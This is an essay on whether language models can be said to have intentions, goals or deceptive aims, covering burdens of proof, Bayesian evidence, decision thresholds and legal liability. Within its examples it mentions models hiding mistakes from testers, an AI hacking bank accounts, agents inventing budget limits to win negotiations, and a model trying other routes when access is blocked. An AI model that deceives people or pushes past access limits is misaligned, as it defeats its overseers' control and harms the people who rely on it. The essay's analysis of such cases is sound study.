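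Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think Morgan's argument for his canon is better than its reputation. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour gives us no reason to think that the higher one evolved. This argument is hard to apply to language models, because training may not build faculties in the same order as evolution. Models could write passable sonnets before they could reliably do long multiplication, so it isn't clear which of their abilities are lower.

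The primatologist Frans de Waal named the opposite error "anthropodenial", the refusal, before looking at the evidence, to accept that other animals have humanlike traits. But he also held, in a passage quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, that anthropomorphism is more dangerous the more distant a species is from us. When a chimpanzee behaved like a person, de Waal could appeal to a common ancestor, which nobody can do for a language model. The charge of anthropodenial is therefore weaker for language models, though it still applies to someone who won't look at the experiments.

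A sceptic can't claim support from statistics just because experimenters usually start from a "null hypothesis" that the animal lacks the ability in question, a practice Andrews and Huss note in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*. Experimenters reject this hypothesis only if their results would be very unlikely were it true, and failing to reject it doesn't show that it is true, since the experiment may have been too small. In *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis* (2014), Andrews and Huss argue that animal research is sometimes biased against humanlike traits, but that proper use of the statistical method isn't to blame. Nor does a preference for missing a real effect over reporting a false one justify the bias, because if the null hypothesis were that the animal *has* the ability, the same caution would protect against wrongly denying it. *Experiment and Animal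 Minds* (2022) proposes that researchers choose the hypothesis with the best evidence as the null, not the most parsimonious one. On that proposal, "the network has no internal record of the board" was a sensible starting point before the work on Othello-GPT but is a worse one now for similar networks.

The computing pioneer Alan Turing objected to holding machines to a standard of proof that we don't apply to other people. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* recounts that he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and in 1950 proposed replacing it with a game in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He considered the objection that nobody could be sure a machine thinks without being that machine, and replied that by this standard nobody could be sure other people think either. We don't constantly argue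 about that, he said, because we have a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing was right that a sceptic can't demand certainty that machines think while accepting much less about her neighbours. But she has better grounds for believing that her neighbours think than what he called a "polite convention". They have brains like hers and grew up as she did, so when they behave as she does, the causes are probably similar. She lacks this evidence about a language model, so it is fair for her to ask for other evidence. Extending the convention to anything that talks well would have included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that some users found convincing.

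People who treat AI as a "mere machine" also have a poor record of predicting it. When an interviewer asked the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1989 whether a computer would ever hold his title, he answered, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" In 1996 the computer Deep Blue stunned him with a pawn sacrifice he had thought no computer would make, and in 1997 it won their rematch. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the case to argue that we shouldn't assume an AI works like a person or behaves like a stereotype of a machine.

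Kasparov was wrong about what a machine could *do*. According to the same page, Deep Blue had no desire to prove itself and no passion for chess, so his defeat is no evidence that machines have minds like ours. But it does count against treating "it's only a machine" as the safe assumption whenever we are unsure, because predictions based on that assumption can also be wrong.

### The same apology from ELIZA and a language model

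Suppose a user types "You deleted my report" and the machine prints "I'm sorry I deleted your report." Someone might take this as a sign that the machine keeps an inner record of its own mistakes and that this record led to the apology. (The record need not involve any feeling of regret.) How much the apology supports this depends on two probabilities: how likely the apology would be if the machine had such a record, and how likely it would be otherwise. Bayes' rule says that

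odds after the apology = odds before × *P*(apology | record) / *P*(apology | no record).

If Weizenbaum had given ELIZA a template that turns any sentence of the form "You did this" into "I'm sorry I did this", ELIZA would print the apology with probability 1 whether or not it had anything to be sorry for. It would apologize even if the user accused it of something impossible. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the apology would not be evidence either way. There is little doubt that ELIZA would have nothing to be sorry for, because anyone who reads the script can see that it contains no record of mistakes.

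Suppose the initial chance that a language model's apologies depend on such a record is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Apologies follow complaints so often in human writing that the model would probably print one anyway. Say the probability of an apology is 0.95 with the record and 0.90 without it. (All these numbers are invented.) The ratio is about 1.06, so an apology raises the 20% to only about 21%. The apology is almost no evidence of such a record in either case, for ELIZA because of a template and for the language model because of its training.

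But this doesn't help the sceptic much. A ratio close to 1 barely changes the probability, so she can't infer from the weakness of the apology that the record doesn't exist. Pigliucci and Boudry likewise argue that missing evidence counts against a claim only if we would expect to find that evidence if the claim were true.

A better test is to accuse the model falsely. Suppose that another program deleted the report and that the model can check a log of its own actions. If its apologies depend on what it did, the probability that it checks the log and tells the user it wasn't responsible might be 0.7. If it apologizes merely because apologies follow complaints, that probability might be 0.1. Correcting the user would then multiply the odds by 7, from 1:4 to 7:4, and raise the 20% to about 64%. Apologizing for something it didn't do would multiply the odds by 0.3/0.9, or one third, and lower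 the 20% to about 8%.

A sceptic could object that 0.1 is too low because the training text also contains people who check before they apologize. She may be right. But if she raises the figure because she thinks the model checks the log and uses what it finds to decide whether to apologize, she has described a model that keeps track of what it did. Her objection would be stronger if it were about remorse, because the false accusation can't test whether the model feels sorry unless somebody can say what a model that felt sorry would do differently.

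### Five claims and their burdens

"Machines have intentions" and "machines have no intentions" are too vague to prove. It helps to break the dispute into narrower claims, leaving aside for now cases where one kind of mistake would do much more harm than the other.

- **The model is goal-directed.** Whoever says this has to name the goal and show that the model's behaviour changes as the goal predicts when circumstances change. For models with tools, researchers have met this burden on some tasks. Someone who denies that a model was pursuing any goal on one of those tasks now has to explain the results in another way.
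- **The model intended this outcome.** The attributor has more to prove here, because a system can pursue one goal and cause something else by accident. She needs evidence that a state aiming at this particular outcome guided what the model did, such as a change in its behaviour when the action would no longer bring the outcome about. Someone who says that the model did *not* intend it, and blames a habit left over from training, has to show that the habit explains the behaviour better.
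- **The model deceived someone.** Again the attributor has to prove it, including the aim to mislead if she uses the word in its ordinary sense. If she uses the biologist's sense, she doesn't have to prove an intention, but then she can't go on to accuse the model of having one.
- **The model chose.** In the modest sense, the attributor has to show that the model compared several options and that the comparison affected what it did. A written list of options is weak evidence, because the model might have printed the same list and ignored it. If she means that the model acted of its own free will in a sense that requires reflecting on its goals and revising them, she has a much heavier burden, which nobody has yet met.
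- **No machine could ever do any of this.** Here the sceptic has the burden. Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, held that anyone who calls something impossible when it isn't obviously so "owes us an argument". Tests of existing models can't supply one, since they say nothing about machines that nobody has built. Descartes took on a burden of this kind in 1637, when he argued that no machine could arrange words so as to reply appropriately to whatever people said to it. Long and Searle take it on too, by arguing that a mind needs a living body or that no program is enough for one. A ban on all machines would also have to cover Putnam's Oscar, whose psychology matches ours by stipulation.

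## How the cost of error changes the standard of proof

People often have to act before anyone has met the burden of proof. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model deliberately hides its mistakes from testers, and she must decide today whether to give it access to the company's payroll. She can suspend judgment about what the model intends, but she still has to grant or refuse access. Her decision should depend partly on how likely her suspicion is to be true and partly on how bad it would be to wrongly grant or wrongly refuse access.

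The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He held that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

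Rudner considered the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let other people decide what to do. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. This doesn't seem to follow, because someone can be 30% confident of something without first deciding on the number. The consequences of an error do affect how carefully researchers should check a figure before they publish it. But researchers can still report how likely it is that a model intends to deceive, and engineers and judges can then weigh the consequences of error in their own decisions.

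### Where the threshold comes from

Let *p* be the probability that the attribution is true. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting on the attribution when it is false, and let *M* be the cost of a miss, which means failing to act on it when it is true. Correct choices cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of not acting is *pM*. Acting is better when

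(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the engineer keeps the model away from the payroll and it was hiding nothing, she loses a little time. If she gives it access and it was hiding its mistakes, people may not get paid. Suppose the second outcome is nine times as bad as the first. Then she should deny access if the probability that the model is hiding mistakes is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

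Now suppose the model has already lost a customer's money, and the company asks a court to hold the model responsible in its place, arguing that the model meant to mislead everyone. If the court agrees and the company is wrong about the model, the customer gets nothing and the company has little reason to fix the fault. If the court refuses and the company is right, the company pays for something the model did on purpose. Suppose the harm from these errors is 9 and 1 respectively. The threshold for agreeing is then a 90% probability that the model meant to mislead everyone. The table compares the two decisions when that probability is 30%. All the numbers are invented.

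| Decision | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model away from the payroll | 0.1 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 |
| Hold the model responsible instead of the company | 0.9 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

It is consistent to take precautions against a model's possible aims while still holding its developer responsible, because a 30% chance that the model has such aims is enough to justify the precautions but not enough to shift the responsibility.

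The formula assumes that acting would be right if the attribution were true, which is doubtful in the second case. A model has no money to pay the customer. If holding the model responsible instead of the company would be a mistake even when the model did intend the harm, no probability of intent is high enough to justify it. The formula also allows only two options, but the engineer may have a third, such as giving the model access under supervision.

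### Does blaming the machine let the company off?

Critics of mental language worry about accountability. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" hides the people who chose the training data and decided to use the output, and recommends that laws reserve "decide" for people and institutions. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, written for the advocacy group EPIC, add that such language helps companies distance themselves from the harm their products do. Salvaggio's objection to "radical intentionalists" is similar. Neither Brookings nor EPIC measures this effect.

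Experiments give the worry some support. In doctoral research, Petersen (2025) found that describing an AI system as an agent can make readers hold it more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. But holding the machine more responsible need not mean holding the company less responsible. In a study described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants tended to blame the company less if the AI seemed human when they divided up the blame, but not when they rated each party separately.

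Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also used separate ratings. In their story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. When the story also included a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants judged the user less harshly than before and the AI about the same. They saw the developer and the AI as causing the losses about equally, so people can apparently hold a machine and its maker responsible at once.

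Juries may have to divide fault into percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to do this for accidents involving AI, and about 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. One participant had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that ran the system, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After hearing this, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

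In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Part of this is arithmetic, since scaling up everyone else's share to make 100% has the same effect. On a stricter count that allows for scaling, it happened in 26 of 95 verdicts. Even the lower figure is awkward for the sceptic with the thermostat, who expects the blame to return to the people who built or instructed the machine. Mental language may not be the main cause of the problem, since participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

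### Misplaced trust and research habits

Another worry is that people will trust a machine too much if it seems human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites considerable evidence that human-like names, faces and conversational styles increase trust, including a meta-analysis of research on robots. Freire and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which wrong advice from an AI assistant made people less accurate than they would have been without it, although consulting the assistant made them more confident. Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues contributed to these effects.

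Most of this evidence concerns how companies design their products, and other people's descriptions of those products may have a different effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that two earlier studies found no overall effect of anthropomorphic or trust-related wording on judgments of AI products, though the effect may depend on the product and the words. The case for regulating a chatbot's voice and personality is therefore stronger than the case for removing "the model wanted" from news reports.

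Researchers may also mislead themselves. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed the abstracts of more than 200,000 computer science papers. They used a program to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of each mention of a system or model. The share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

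These figures show that the language is common and spreading, but not that it is wrong or harmful. Careful reports of strong evidence for deception could raise the count, as could careless metaphors. Ibrahim and Cheng use examples to argue that the language does harm. For instance, researchers who think of a model's flattery as a human vice may try to fix it by prompting the model to be more independent, and overlook remedies that don't resemble advice to a person. But they also accept that comparisons with people have led to real advances, and they don't want researchers to give up such comparisons entirely.

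### What people miss if they treat a model as inert

Refusing every mental description could also do harm. If it leads people to expect too little of models, as Shevlin fears, they might skip a precaution. The evidence for this harm is less direct than the evidence on blame, and consists mainly of cases in which models did things that few people would expect of a tool.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, an AI agent had to set up a web server while its environment kept failing because of problems such as missing components or file permission errors. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software deals. Some agents invented budget limits to get better terms, although nothing in their instructions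 suggested this tactic.

An engineer who wants to keep a model out of the payroll system needs to know that it may try another way in when she blocks the first. If she expects it to stop when a command fails, she will be unprepared. But she can predict this behavior without saying that the model *intends* to get in. Gervais and Nay cite the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but still create risks. Someone who takes that view can adopt every precaution the engineer would. But people who are convinced that a model is like a thermostat may reject the prediction along with the word "intends".

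### Liability without a guilty machine

Gervais and Nay argue that courts use legal intent to decide who is responsible for what, and that it has never been simply a description of someone's state of mind. In one well-known American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable person. Corporations have no minds, but courts also convict them of crimes by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended.

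Gervais and Nay would apply existing legal rules to AI systems. A company that authorizes an AI agent to negotiate must honour the deals the agent makes within that authority, even if nobody at the company foresaw the terms. If a chatbot injures someone, a court can ask whether the company should have foreseen the danger and designed the product differently. A court took roughly this approach when it let a claim against Character.AI go ahead after the suicide of a fourteen-year-old user. It did not need to find that the chatbot was conscious or meant any harm. Similarly, the keeper of a dog known to be dangerous can be liable for a bite, whatever the dog intended. The EU is going further. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its rules impose strict liability for AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

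Criminal law is harder, because punishment normally requires a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay would ask whether the people who released the machine consciously ignored a serious risk. They would not look for a guilty mind in the machine itself, since nobody can meaningfully punish or shame it.

They also think responsibility disappears when courts treat an AI system's behaviour as legally meaningless, because everyone involved can then use the system's autonomy as an excuse. Brookings fears the same result from the opposite mistake of describing the system as too much of an agent. A clear rule about who has to pay would address both worries, and it would work equally well whether the accident report used the word "decided" or the phrase "produced an output" for what the model did.

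A court can order a company to pay for a report its model deleted without knowing whether the model meant to delete it, or whether machines can have intentions at all. But courts still need much of the evidence that philosophers argue about. To decide whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional for some legal purpose, Gervais and Nay would consider whether it chooses its own means and keeps to its objective when it meets obstacles. Whether a developer was reckless also depends on what it knew about such behaviour. Courts don't need to decide whether a state that guides the behaviour is *really* an intention. So a ruling that a machine "intended" something would be poor evidence that it did, since courts say this of corporations too.

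### Costs don't change what is true

A critic could correctly object that the consequences of error have no bearing on whether a machine has intentions. The engineer and the court in the example started from the same 30% probability, and neither had any reason to change it. The fact that overlooking a hostile aim would be disastrous doesn't make a model more likely to have one. If calling a model deceptive helps its developer escape blame, that is a reason to name the developer in the same sentence, but it isn't evidence that the model deceived nobody.

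Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that human-like descriptions of these systems are inaccurate and that they serve the interests of large technology companies. But a company could also avoid blame by pointing to a machine that really did intend the harm. Describing machines in human terms may therefore weaken accountability whether or not those descriptions are true, and careful wording and clear liability rules can reduce that risk.

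Acting on a low probability can also encourage people to believe more than the evidence supports. Freire and colleagues discuss a proposal by the psychologist Justin Barrett that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does much less harm than missing a real one. If he is right, our impression that something has intentions comes from a habit that takes very little evidence to trigger. The habit may have kept our ancestors alive, but it would also have made them often detect agents that weren't there. The engineer can avoid believing too much by keeping the model away from the payroll while still thinking that it is probably hiding nothing.
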